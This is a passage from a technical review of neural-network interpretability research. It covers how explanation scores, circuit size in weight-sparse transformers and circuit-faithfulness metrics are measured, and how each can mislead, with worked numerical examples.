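All these tests measure whether a description helps someone predict activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* treats the description as a claim that can be false and tests it in two ways. In the observational test, "this unit represents years" means that the unit is active on all inputs that refer to a year, and only on those. In the intervention test, it means that the model uses the unit to represent years when it computes its output.

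The observational test is stricter than a correlation. Suppose 100 passages refer to a year, and the unit is active on 60 of them and on 60 unrelated passages. The "all" part of the claim fails for 40% of the passages that refer to a year, and the "only" part fails for half of the unit's activations. The correlation could still be high if the activations on the unrelated passages are weak.

An intervention can also test whether the model uses a unit in the way its description suggests. A researcher could take a sentence about 1950, give the unit the activation it has in a sentence about 1980, and check whether the model's predictions change accordingly. If they don't, the unit may be active whenever a year appears without the model relying on it. As reported in the previous section, even GPT-4's most confident descriptions of GPT-2 XL units did badly on both tests. An architecture could therefore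 have a high average explanation score even though its units have little effect on how the model handles the concepts in their descriptions.

### When a difference in scores counts

A comparison of two architectures should use the same corpus, describing model, scoring model and way of choosing examples for both, and researchers need to repeat it with several draws of examples. Bai and Ma used the same models and scoring methods for CRATE and GPT-2, but CRATE's largest lead in simulation score was only 0.07. In van der Ben and colleagues' experiment, a new draw changed the average by as much as 0.44. SAE features and feedforward units may not be equally sensitive to the draw, so only repeated draws could show whether CRATE's lead is stable.

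Each architecture also needs its own random-weights baseline, because two architectures may score differently before training. Suppose architecture A scores 0.80 when trained and 0.76 with random weights, while B scores 0.74 and 0.66. A scores higher, but training added only 0.04 to its score, compared with 0.08 for B. The random weights should be about as large as the trained ones, since Heap and colleagues found that such networks resembled trained networks more closely than the step-0 versions did. Bai and Ma's half-trained CRATE is a partial substitute for this baseline, because it has already learned a great deal.

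This baseline can't show which architecture is more interpretable, because training may replace simple features for single words with more abstract ones that are harder to describe. That would lower the score of a network that had learned more. A measure such as token entropy helps distinguish single-word features from abstract ones.

The description also needs a baseline. Zhang and Wang argue that a description counts as evidence only if it predicts new activations better than an uninformative one. The simplest baseline is a blank description, but Chen's results suggest it is better to swap descriptions between features and also report the best score a rule can reach without any description.

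Finally, the test needs inactive examples that are hard to reject, because overly broad descriptions pass easily on random text. For a feature described as "development in an economic context", these could include passages about child development or software development. A feature that only detects the word "development" would be active on these passages, and the description would fail.

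## Does a smaller circuit mean a more interpretable model?

Explanation scores rate units one at a time, so they don't measure how many units a network needs for a task or how those units connect. Circuit size measures both. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used it to compare ordinary transformers with transformers in which most weights are zero. They reasoned that an interpretable model's parts should be easy to separate, so a small, self-contained circuit should be enough for each simple behaviour.

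### Sparse weights, activations and circuits

Researchers use the word "sparsity" for several properties of a network. A short post by one of the OpenAI researchers, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, separates three of them:

- **Activation sparsity:** each feature is active only occasionally.
- **Circuit sparsity:** most features have no connection to most other features.
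- **Weight sparsity:** most weights are zero. This guarantees circuit sparsity if one treats the network's own neurons and residual channels (the coordinates of the residual stream) as its features.

Most of the designs in earlier sections, such as SoLU and SAEs, target activations and don't limit how many connections a unit has. Gao and colleagues call even a mixture-of-experts model dense, because almost all of its weights are nonzero. For a given input, someone studying such a model has few active units to examine but may have to follow thousands of weights from each one.

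Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they zeroed all but the largest weights in every matrix, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also zeroed three quarters of the activations at each point in the network. Moderate activation sparsity improved the results further, so sparse weights may not account for the whole gain.

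### Counting nodes and edges

In these circuits, a node is a single neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads from one residual channel and writes to another therefore makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges. These circuits are much finer-grained than circuits whose nodes are whole attention heads.

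The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of some Python code. In one, it closes a string with a single or a double quote. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because ".add" should follow the first and "+=" the second. For each task, they looked for a small circuit as follows:

1. Give every node an on-off switch, called a mask, that applies to all prompts and token positions. Switching a node off freezes its activation at its average over the training data, which is mean ablation.
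2. Adjust the masks to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for each node that stays on. A switch has no slope for training to follow, so the researchers used the slope of a smooth curve in its place.
3. Find the number of nodes at which the circuit just reaches a task loss of 0.15, after rescaling and shifting its final outputs.
4. Count the edges between the remaining nodes.

A loss of 0.15 means that the circuit gives the correct token a probability of about 86%, since −ln(0.86) is about 0.15. The result is the smallest circuit found in the search, which may not be the smallest that exists. Gao and colleagues tried 256 combinations of search settings for each model and task, and they found much smaller circuits with their masks than with a simpler method that ranks nodes by their estimated effect. If the search works better on sparse models than on dense ones, that will also affect the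 measured difference in circuit size.

They then took the geometric mean over the tasks. If E₁ to E₂₀ are the edge counts, it is

G = (E₁ × E₂ × … × E₂₀)^(1/20)

For three circuits of 10, 100 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1,000,000, which is 100. The ordinary average is 370, mostly because of the largest circuit. With the geometric mean, halving a 10-edge circuit improves the score as much as halving a 1,000-edge circuit, so no single task dominates.

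The disadvantage of the geometric mean is that a very large circuit on one task hardly affects the score. If 19 circuits have 100 edges each and the last has 10,000, the ordinary average is 595 but the geometric mean is only 126. A model could score well even if nobody could follow its circuit for the hardest task.

### Sixteen times fewer edges

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with similar pretraining loss, and varied the task loss that the circuits had to reach. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. This is a well-matched comparison in two important respects, because neither a worse model nor a less accurate circuit can explain the difference. Matching the pretraining loss was necessary, since training a sparse model on more text lowered its loss but generally enlarged its circuits. (The section "What must be held equal,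 and what does the gain cost?" covers the extra computing power that sparse models need.)

They also tested whether the circuits were necessary. When they ablated only the nodes in a circuit, performance on the task collapsed. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, replicated the main results but argues that the circuits may not match what the model computes (see the next section).

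Counting edges also favors sparse models. The masks remove nodes, but the score counts every nonzero weight between two remaining nodes as an edge. Suppose a circuit keeps 20 residual channels and 20 neurons that read from them. In a dense model, this part of the circuit has 400 edges. In a model where one weight in 100 is nonzero, 20 channels and 20 neurons picked at random would have about four edges between them. The search picks nodes that work together, so a real sparse circuit would have more than four, but it could still have far fewer than 400.

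A person who wants to check every connection does have less to check in the smaller circuit, so the measure isn't simply wrong. But many of the 400 dense weights may hardly matter for the task, and a search that removed edges directly could discard them. The 16-fold figure therefore probably overstates how much larger a dense model's circuits have to be. Gao and colleagues agree that removing edges would be better, and say they removed nodes because it was computationally simpler.

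### A circuit with nine edges

The researchers also read three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose them because they looked simple. The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges and performs its task almost perfectly.

An attention head gives more weight to positions whose key matches the query at the current position, and what it copies from them is their value. Given the code print('hello, the circuit works like this:

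1. At the token that contains the opening quote, a neuron in the first feedforward layer detects that there is a quote. It responds to both kinds.
2. A second neuron in the same layer indicates the kind of quote. It is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
3. Much later in the network, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's as its value. Its query at the end of the string is always about the same, so it gives most of its weight to the opening quote.
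4. The head copies the negative value from that position, which makes a single closing quote more likely.

The circuit's main parts are the two neurons, the key channel, and the value channel. Together they have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. With so few edges, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could work out this circuit from the weights alone, without knowing the task in advance.

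They are less optimistic about the circuit that decides whether to close one list bracket or two. One attention channel detects open brackets, and its head averages this signal over the preceding tokens. Two open brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. A second head turns the average into a yes-or-no signal for a nested list. (The section "Does the changed model help people debug, edit or audit it?" covers the failures that the researchers predicted from this averaging.)

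| Parts of the circuit | Edges attached to them |
|---|---|
| String closing: 2 neurons and 2 attention channels | 41 |
| Tracking a variable's type: 7 attention channels | 100 |
| Bracket counting: 6 channels | 283 |
| Bracket counting, parts left out of the description: 11 attention channels and 48 neurons | 1,217 |

Gao and colleagues' simplified diagram of the bracket circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, fewer than the string circuit has. But the bracket circuit's main channels have about seven times as many connections to the rest of the network as the string circuit's, even without counting the parts left out of the diagram. The researchers think the bracket circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task. Circuit size includes only the edges inside the circuit, so it doesn't show whether a part does one job or many.

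### Smaller circuits with less simple parts

Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability, although Barez and colleagues, in summarising this work, describe smaller circuits as more interpretable. Gao and colleagues concede that many nodes are still polysemantic, especially in circuits for harder tasks, and that a concept is often spread over several nodes that also do other things. Across all the training text, one channel in the string circuit was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, but Gao and colleagues say they picked this example because it was unusually clean.

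The circuits they describe are also simpler than the ones their search found. They removed by hand some remaining nodes that had a negligible effect. In the bracket circuit, they also removed parts that seemed redundant and scaled up others to compensate. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition, so they checked how redundant the parts were. Removing one attention layer's contribution to the channel that tracks list depth raised the model's overall loss by 0.004. Replacing it with a rescaled copy of an earlier layer's contribution raised the loss by only 0.0007, so the contribution was mostly but not entirely redundant.

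Another experiment ranked the models in the opposite order to circuit size. It replaced every node's activation with one of two fixed values, to test whether the circuits needed only on-off signals. If a node's exact strength matters, an explanation has to cover that strength as well as when the node is active. With the total number of weights fixed, making more of them zero shrank the circuits but generally made them work worse with on-off signals. The results were noisy, and a node can be understandable without being on or off. For example, the channel for list depth has three meaningful levels: outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested list. Still, sparser weights seem to produce circuits with fewer parts, each of which is harder to describe.

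### Explaining one weight at a time

If a sparse model is easier to understand in general, its weights should make sense outside the 20 chosen tasks too. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this for single weights in feedforward layers. They set a weight to zero and found the positions in a large sample of text where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote 100 short Python functions, each meant to predict from nearby tokens where the weight matters.

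To score a function f, they removed the weight everywhere except where f is true, and then everywhere except where f is false. Let L₀ be the model's normal loss, L₁ its loss without the weight, and L(f) and L(not f) the losses in these two tests. Then

recovery = 1 − (L(f) − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L(not f) − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it only where f is true lowers the loss to 2.001, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it only where f is false lowers the loss to 2.009, so inverse is 0.1. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, which here is 0.9 and meets the 0.75 threshold for passing. The function f must also be true at no more than half of all positions, which rules out descriptions like "always".

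Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested Gao and colleagues' sparse model, a sparse and a dense model that Drori trained on simple stories, and the ordinary small language model Pythia-70M. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed each test. For the strictest test, a weight's average score over ten new text samples had to pass reliably.

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
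|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The best comparison is between Drori's two models, which share an architecture. The sparse model's rate is less than twice the dense model's on the same text, but more than six times as high under the strictest test. A conference abstract of the same research, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports rates of 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones. These figures match those from the test on one new sample, so they make both kinds of model look more interpretable than the strictest test does.

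Part of the gap may arise because a dense model spreads its computation over many more weights, so removing one often changes the loss too little to measure reliably. Very few weights in the dense models had a large effect on the loss, whereas the sparse models had many, and about a quarter of those passed the strictest test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that the sparse models also did better among weights with similar effects, so effect size can't explain the whole gap.

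Most of the functions only check whether the current token belongs to a short list. One weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters at "import" and "from", and its function accounts for nearly all of the weight's effect. That function describes when the weight matters, but not what it contributes to the prediction. A function can also be too simple to describe its weight. In the string-closing circuit, the same quote mark can open or close a string, so for one weight the best function that looked only at the current token scored −0.98. A function that could also look back up to eight tokens scored 0.83. The pass rates therefore partly measure what a short function can express.

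Looking at single weights can also show that a unit with a simple label does several things. One neuron in Drori's sparse model seems to detect verbs of speech such as "whispered". Among the 20 input weights with the largest effects, some respond to those verbs, some lower the neuron's activation for verbs like "thought" and "believed", and others respond to punctuation. The neuron counts as one node in a circuit even if a person has to understand all of these roles.

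### Sparse circuits from an ordinary model

Researchers have to train a weight-sparse model from scratch, so its circuits don't directly explain the models people already use. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds of model by training a sparse model together with maps between its activations and a dense model's. When they changed the quote type in the sparse model and used the maps to make the same change in the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with the other kind of quote.

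Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, instead rewrite the dense model's own weights. They approximate a weight matrix W by the product of two sparse matrices, A and B:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a new unit. The unit reads from the few inputs with nonzero entries in its column of A, computes one number, and writes to the few outputs with nonzero entries in its row of B. The researchers choose the nonzero entries so that AB gives nearly the same outputs as W on sample text. They can then rank the new units and ablate all but the best.

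Yan and colleagues compared these units with those of a transcoder, a separately trained network that imitates a feedforward layer with sparse features. They compared circuits only when the two altered models' losses were within 0.001 of each other. On four tasks in GPT-2 Small, their circuits needed fewer edges than the transcoder's to preserve the behaviour, and ablating fewer edges was enough to destroy it. They found the same advantage in larger models, including one with 27 billion weights, although there they replaced only one matrix.

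When they replaced all 48 attention and feedforward matrices in GPT-2 Small, the errors accumulated and the loss was 3.90. Adjusting the nonzero values reduced the loss to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a weight-sparse model they trained from scratch with equally many nonzero weights. The two models had circuits of similar size on two tasks. On the other two tasks, ablating the from-scratch model's circuits barely reduced performance or even improved it. But about a third of that model's weights were nonzero, compared with one in 1,000 in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, so the experiment is weak evidence about how well very sparse training works.

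The two papers also count edges differently. Yan and colleagues count every nonzero weight attached to a selected unit, so their count is more comparable to the 41 edges around the string circuit than to the 9 inside it.

Their evidence that people can understand the new units is thin. For one task, which requires choosing a larger number, they inspected six highly ranked units. Four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two to syntax or names. They based these labels on each unit's 20 strongest activations, so the labels have the same weakness as the SoLU ratings. They also caution against assuming that every unit is monosemantic.

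### Ordinary neurons as a baseline

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found small circuits in Llama 3.1 8B without altering the model or training an SAE. The model's task was to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". The researchers ranked units by their estimated effect on the choice of verb form, kept the top ones, and replaced the others with their average values.

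Earlier researchers often compared SAE features with the coordinates of a feedforward layer's output, which, like those of the residual stream, have no special meaning. Arora and colleagues used the neurons inside the layer instead, and their circuits were about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating effects then made neuron circuits as small as circuits of SAE features. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the behaviour, and ablating them removed almost all of it.

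Much of the apparent advantage of SAE features therefore came from a poor baseline and a weak search. Anyone who claims that a new architecture or an SAE gives smaller circuits now has to compare it with the neurons of an ordinary model.

A circuit of only 200 neurons isn't necessarily easy to read, because there can be many connections between them. In a separate test, Arora and colleagues started with the top 1,000 neurons and removed connections instead of neurons. To preserve just over 80% of the behaviour, they had to keep about 100,000 connections, which is too many to check by hand.

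They also traced how the chat version of the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The search found 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made it name the capital of another state. But the researchers had to leave out more than 90% of the circuit to get an account a person could follow. They say their circuits still contain too many neurons for people to interpret easily.

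Their results also raise a question about Gao and colleagues' dense baseline, whose nodes include every point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. In a weight-sparse model, each neuron connects to only a few of these channels, which makes single channels more likely to acquire a meaning during training. This pressure is much weaker in a dense model, whose circuits may need many channels to represent a single feature. Some of the 16-fold difference could therefore come from using single channels as nodes, which suits the dense model badly, but neither study measured how much.

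## Does the extracted circuit show what the model computes?

Circuit size is useful only if the circuit works the same way as the model it came from. Otherwise, the roughly 16-fold difference in circuit size between dense and sparse models could reflect how researchers search for circuits rather than how the models compute. Drori's replication, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, gives several reasons to take this possibility seriously.

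### A circuit that works for the wrong reason

The usual tests of a circuit are sufficiency (the model can still do the task when everything else is ablated) and necessity (the model fails when the circuit is ablated). A third test checks whether the circuit agrees with the full model on prompts unlike those used to find it. A faithful circuit should give the same answers as the model, including the same mistakes.

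A circuit can be sufficient and necessary without being the reason the model succeeds. Suppose a model must choose between "he" and "she". Its margin is the score it gives the correct pronoun minus the score it gives the wrong one, so a positive margin means a correct answer. Node A adds 3 to the margin, node B subtracts 3, and the rest of the model adds 1.

| What remains after ablation | Margin | Answer |
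|---|---|---|
| The full model | 3 − 3 + 1 = 1 | Correct |
| Only A | 3 | Correct |
| Everything except A | −3 + 1 = −2 | Wrong |
| Everything except A and B | 1 | Correct |
| Only A and B | 3 − 3 = 0 | Undecided |

A and B cancel, and the model answers correctly without either of them. A search for a small circuit could still settle on A alone, which does the task with three times the full model's margin. A also seems necessary, because removing only A lets B push the model to the wrong answer. An explanation based on A would therefore pass tests of sufficiency and necessity and still be wrong. If A and B responded to a cue that stopped matching the correct pronoun on new prompts, they would still cancel in the full model, but the circuit would start making mistakes.

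### Drori's replication

Drori trained one dense and three weight-sparse transformers, each with two layers, on 2 billion tokens of simple stories. The sparse models kept one weight in 64, 200 or 500. Drori then extracted circuits for three tasks:

- **Pronouns:** continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she".
- **Indirect objects:** continue "when rita was at the house, alex hugged" with "him" or "her", which should match the first name.
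- **Question marks:** end a sentence with a question mark or a full stop.

On the first two tasks, all the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the question-mark task, only two of the three did, and the reduction was smaller. Drori counted nodes, not edges, so these results avoid the advantage that counting edges gives sparse models. But the models had between 0.5 and 1.4 million nonzero weights, and Drori did not try to equalise these counts.

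Drori extracted circuits with Gao and colleagues' search but made one important change, replacing ablated activations with zero instead of their average because this usually gave much smaller circuits. In a reply to the post, a researcher who had run similar experiments reported generally finding the opposite.

### Four ways the circuits differed from the model

Drori tested whether the search could find a circuit for something the model doesn't do. In a nonsense version of the pronoun task, the next word had to be "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. A circuit of about 30 nodes reached a loss below 0.05, or about 95% probability on the target word. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

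The real task needed a smaller circuit than the nonsense task, so circuit size is somewhat informative. But the nonsense task still needed only 30 nodes, though there was no reason for the model to learn it. The search was probably easier because the model already distinguishes male from female names, and the search only had to connect that distinction to different words. Even so, the result shows that a small circuit with a low loss isn't enough evidence that the model has the mechanism. A nonsense task is a useful baseline for circuit size, much as a random network is for explanation scores.

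A circuit for the real pronoun task had a second problem. In the full model, an attention head gives most of its weight to the name when predicting the pronoun. The circuit contained none of the query or key nodes that produce this pattern, so the head spread its weight evenly over all the tokens. The circuit still worked because its value nodes responded strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so the average over all the tokens contained information about the name and little else. The circuit therefore doesn't show how the full model finds the name.

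A node could also represent something different in the circuit than in the full model, because its activation depends on the nodes it reads from and extraction ablates most of those. One node was negative on female names in the circuit but positive on male names in the full model. Another detected questions in the circuit, but its activation at the end of a sentence in the full model didn't indicate whether the sentence was a question. Labels based on these nodes' activations in the circuit would be wrong for the full model.

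The clearest failure was on new inputs. For the indirect-object task, Drori searched for circuits using only prompts with one male and one female name. Two rules solve all such prompts. The intended rule is to match the gender of the first name, and the other is to choose the opposite of the second name's gender. When both names have the same gender, the unintended rule always gives the wrong pronoun.

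The full model, with one nonzero weight in 200, was right 89% of the time on mixed-gender prompts and 81% of the time on same-gender prompts, so it must have relied mainly on the first name. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starting masks and data orders, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts. Guessing would give about 50%, so these circuits were following the wrong rule.

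Adding same-gender prompts to the search would have ruled out these circuits, but that fix depends on knowing which alternative rule to look for, as Drori did. Researchers studying a behaviour that nobody understands yet won't know which prompts to add. The runs also differed only in their random starts, so a researcher who ran the search once could have ended up with either rule.

### How LayerNorm amplifies what is left

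LayerNorm may be part of the explanation. Ablating most of a model shrinks the residual stream, so the final LayerNorm scales up what remains by a larger factor.

Suppose 50 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction of the correct answer, for a total of 5, and the whole vector has a size of 10. LayerNorm divides by the size, leaving 0.5 in the correct direction. A circuit that keeps only five of these nodes contributes 0.5 before LayerNorm. If ablation shrinks the whole vector to a size of 1, LayerNorm again leaves 0.5, so the five nodes appear to have the same effect as all 50.

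Drori tested this by running the full model on each batch of text, recording the number by which each LayerNorm divides, and using the same numbers in the circuit. In the example above, the circuit's contribution would then be 0.5/10 = 0.05, a tenth of the full model's. With the scales frozen this way, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

However, freezing the scale didn't reliably make the circuits more faithful. Circuits found with frozen scales did better on same-gender prompts in the model with one nonzero weight in 200, but worse in a smaller model with one in 64. Drori found this surprising and suggests that the search settings might be responsible. Each model and task had one tuning process, and all 100 runs shared the resulting settings, so one model may have had lucky settings and the other unlucky ones. Drori still considers freezing the right choice in principle,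 but it doesn't fix the whole problem.

Gao and colleagues' circuits may have a similar advantage. After the search, Gao and colleagues fit a scale and a shift to each circuit's final outputs, which can turn a weak preference for the correct token into a confident one. They say it is unclear whether this step is principled in general.

### What the failures count against

Drori concludes that the extraction method is flawed, not that weight-sparse training is. Nobody yet knows whether sparse models would still have smaller circuits if the search also had to find faithful ones. The dense model's circuits come from the same search, so they could be unfaithful too, and correcting the search could make the difference between the models either larger or smaller. (The section "Do modular weights mean separate functions?" covers a comparison of vision models at matched circuit fidelity.)

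Drori's results also apply more directly to zero ablation than to the mean ablation that Gao and colleagues used. Drori suggests in hindsight that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though those circuits would have had around 100 nodes even for a simple task like matching a pronoun to a name. If so, choosing the ablation that gave the smallest circuits may have made the circuits less faithful.

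Gao and colleagues defend mean ablation by arguing that unusual activations should harm performance much more often than they help, so the method is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is. This argument is reasonable for a circuit chosen in advance but weaker for one found by a search, because the search looks for the unusual combinations of ablations that help. They also rely on their necessity test, but the example with nodes A and B shows that a misleading circuit can pass it.

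They got better evidence by using the bracket-counting circuit to predict that the full model would fail on certain new prompts, which it did (see "Does the changed model help people debug, edit or audit it?"). This supports the claim that one circuit, which they studied closely by hand, is faithful, but it doesn't show that the circuits behind the 16-fold average are equally faithful.

Drori also tried measuring faithfulness directly, by checking how many of the model's 20 most important nodes were in the circuit. A node's importance was how much ablating it alone increased task loss. Every circuit that Drori examined scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and had no obvious meaning, and Drori suspects they mainly keep activations in their normal range. A circuit that leaves them out may still explain the behaviour, so Drori wasn't convinced this was the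 right measure.

### Simplifications that fail on unfamiliar inputs

The same problem arises when researchers simplify a model without extracting a circuit. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers to close brackets in sequences with 20 bracket types, nested up to 10 deep. The second attention layer finds the bracket to close, and the researchers simplified its queries and keys by keeping only the few directions in which they varied most.

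With just four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. On structures absent from training, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The simplification seemed to keep broad features, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and lose finer distinctions that the original model needed on harder inputs.

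In a different simplification, Friedman and colleagues replaced the attention pattern with one that put all its weight on the highest-scoring position. The simplified model matched the original on unseen structures but slightly outperformed it on sequences nested more deeply than those in training. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have overestimated how well the original handles deep nesting.

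The researchers also trained four-layer models on Java code and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplified attention heads agreed with the originals less often in the unseen languages. The largest drop came from a head that seems to copy repeated text, like the two-head circuit described in the first section. When the next character belonged to a name that had already appeared, simplifying this head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on another language. Agreement was not noticeably lower on Java functions with deeper nesting, so unfamiliar inputs don't always reveal a simplification's errors. All the models were small, and the researchers simplified one component at a time. They suspect that simplifying a whole circuit would have a larger effect.

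A likely reason for these failures is that the features with the most variation aren't always the ones that matter. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a simple example in which a network represents one easy feature and one hard one. Keeping only the two directions with the most variation preserved perfect accuracy on the easy feature but left accuracy on the hard one at chance. Accuracy on the hard feature improved only when at least four directions were kept.

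### Stricter tests

A stricter test has to vary the parts of the model that an explanation treats as irrelevant. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* does this by swapping activations between inputs. The researcher first states a hypothesis about what each relevant node represents and which nodes don't matter. If the hypothesis is right, two kinds of swap should leave performance unchanged.

Suppose the input is a list of three numbers, and the hypothesis is that one node represents whether the first number is greater than 3. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so replacing the node's activation on one list with its activation on the other should not affect the model's performance. If another node is irrelevant under the hypothesis, replacing its activation with its activation on any random input should not affect performance either. Causal scrubbing makes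 as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows, all at once, and measures how much the model's performance changes.

Redwood Research prefers swaps to zero or mean ablation because swapping preserves a node's usual range of activations while breaking their connection to the current input. Calling a node irrelevant usually means only that its output contains no information the task needs, and a later layer may still depend on the node having activations of a typical size.

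Even this test can miss a problem if researchers only look for a drop in performance. In the earlier example, researchers could keep node A and take all other activations from a random prompt. If that prompt has the same correct pronoun, the margin is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. If it has the other pronoun, the contributions of B and the rest of the model change sign, so the margin is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. The circuit is correct in both cases, but its average margin is 3 while the full model's is 1, which is a sign of a problem. Redwood Research also acknowledges that causal scrubbing can't rule out every incorrect hypothesis.

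Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits are not fully faithful by this standard. Nodes that should be interchangeable are interchangeable only on some tasks, and early results suggested that random swaps were a much harder test for a circuit than mean ablation. They also warn against taking the swapped activations only from a matching prompt with the opposite answer. In their task about sets and strings, both prompts in a pair contain the same variable name. Swapping between them doesn't change the nodes that copy the name, so the search can leave those nodes out even though the model depends on them.

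Another reply to Drori's post came from a researcher who had seen similar failures when extracting circuits from models split into simpler sets of weights. They argue that ablating everything outside a circuit lets a search select nodes whose effects cancel in just the right way. Their remedy is to ablate different subsets of the outside nodes, chosen either at random or by an adversarial optimiser that looks for the subsets that raise the loss most.

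This would expose the circuit containing only A, because an adversary could leave B active and ablate the rest, which reduces the margin to 0. Random ablation would also find this combination eventually, because there are only four ways to keep or ablate B and the rest. The researcher adds that the adversary needs limits, because it could otherwise exploit random noise to break a faithful circuit. Making it use the same subset for a whole batch of prompts prevents it from tailoring the ablation to each one. The researcher also claims that this removes the need to freeze LayerNorm, but doesn't report a test on Drori's models.

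Drori expects attribution graphs, another kind of circuit, to be more faithful because the method for shrinking them doesn't directly optimise the task loss. Researchers often build these graphs with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers. But *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model in which the transcoders replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same outputs. Common sparsity penalties encouraged this replacement. Here too, a preference for sparse explanations can favour an account that matches only the model's behaviour, though the evidence from real language models is preliminary.

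### The score depends on the ablation

Researchers who agree to measure faithfulness still have to choose how. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used exactly the same ablation method. They then tested how much such choices matter for a well-known circuit in GPT-2. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the circuit should continue with "Mary". Its score is

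faithfulness = 100 × (margin of the circuit) / (margin of the full model)

where the margin is again the score of the correct name minus that of the wrong one. The researchers who discovered the circuit had reported 87%. They ablated whole nodes, used average activations, and treated each node as part of the circuit only at certain token positions.

Miller and colleagues changed these choices one at a time. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Replacing activations with those from other prompts generally gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, and ignoring token positions also lowered scores. Across all combinations, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. The version that best represented the original hypothesis, which used edges at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%.

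A circuit that scores above 100% is no better than one that scores 100%. In the example with nodes A and B, the circuit containing only A would score 300% because the search removed B, which opposed A.

The score also depended on whether averaging came before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging the margins first gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. The original researchers averaged first, which gave the lower score. The circuit matched the model well on average but badly on many individual prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

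Knowing a model's algorithm doesn't always settle which ablation is right. Miller and colleagues tested small transformers that a compiler had built from programs. In the model for a program that calculates what fraction of the characters so far are "x", one edge matters only because it provides each token's position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the edge has to be in the circuit, but swapping activations between inputs leaves it intact, so the edge can be left out.

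In earlier work, three search methods based on swapping seemed to miss part of the correct circuit because the researchers had defined that circuit using zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues defined it using swaps, all three methods recovered it perfectly. The two definitions differ on whether working out positions is part of the task, so neither is simply wrong.

A comparison of architectures needs to use the same ablation for both models and check that the result holds under other ablations. The same ablation may still affect the models differently. Three quarters of the activations at each point in Gao and colleagues' sparse models are zero, so setting an activation to zero gives it an ordinary value there, but zero may be unusual in a dense model.

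### Do dense and sparse models share a circuit?

A sparse model's circuits would be more useful for understanding ordinary models if it solved tasks the same way a dense model does. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers with about 416 million weights to predict the next command in short logical proofs. They mainly compared a dense model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero, which is far less sparse than Gao and colleagues' sparsest models.

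They listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in each model's circuit. They measured overlap as the number of heads in both lists divided by the number in at least one. If the lists share eight heads, the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. On prompts that both models solved, the average overlap was 0.666, which suggests that the circuits used mostly the same heads.

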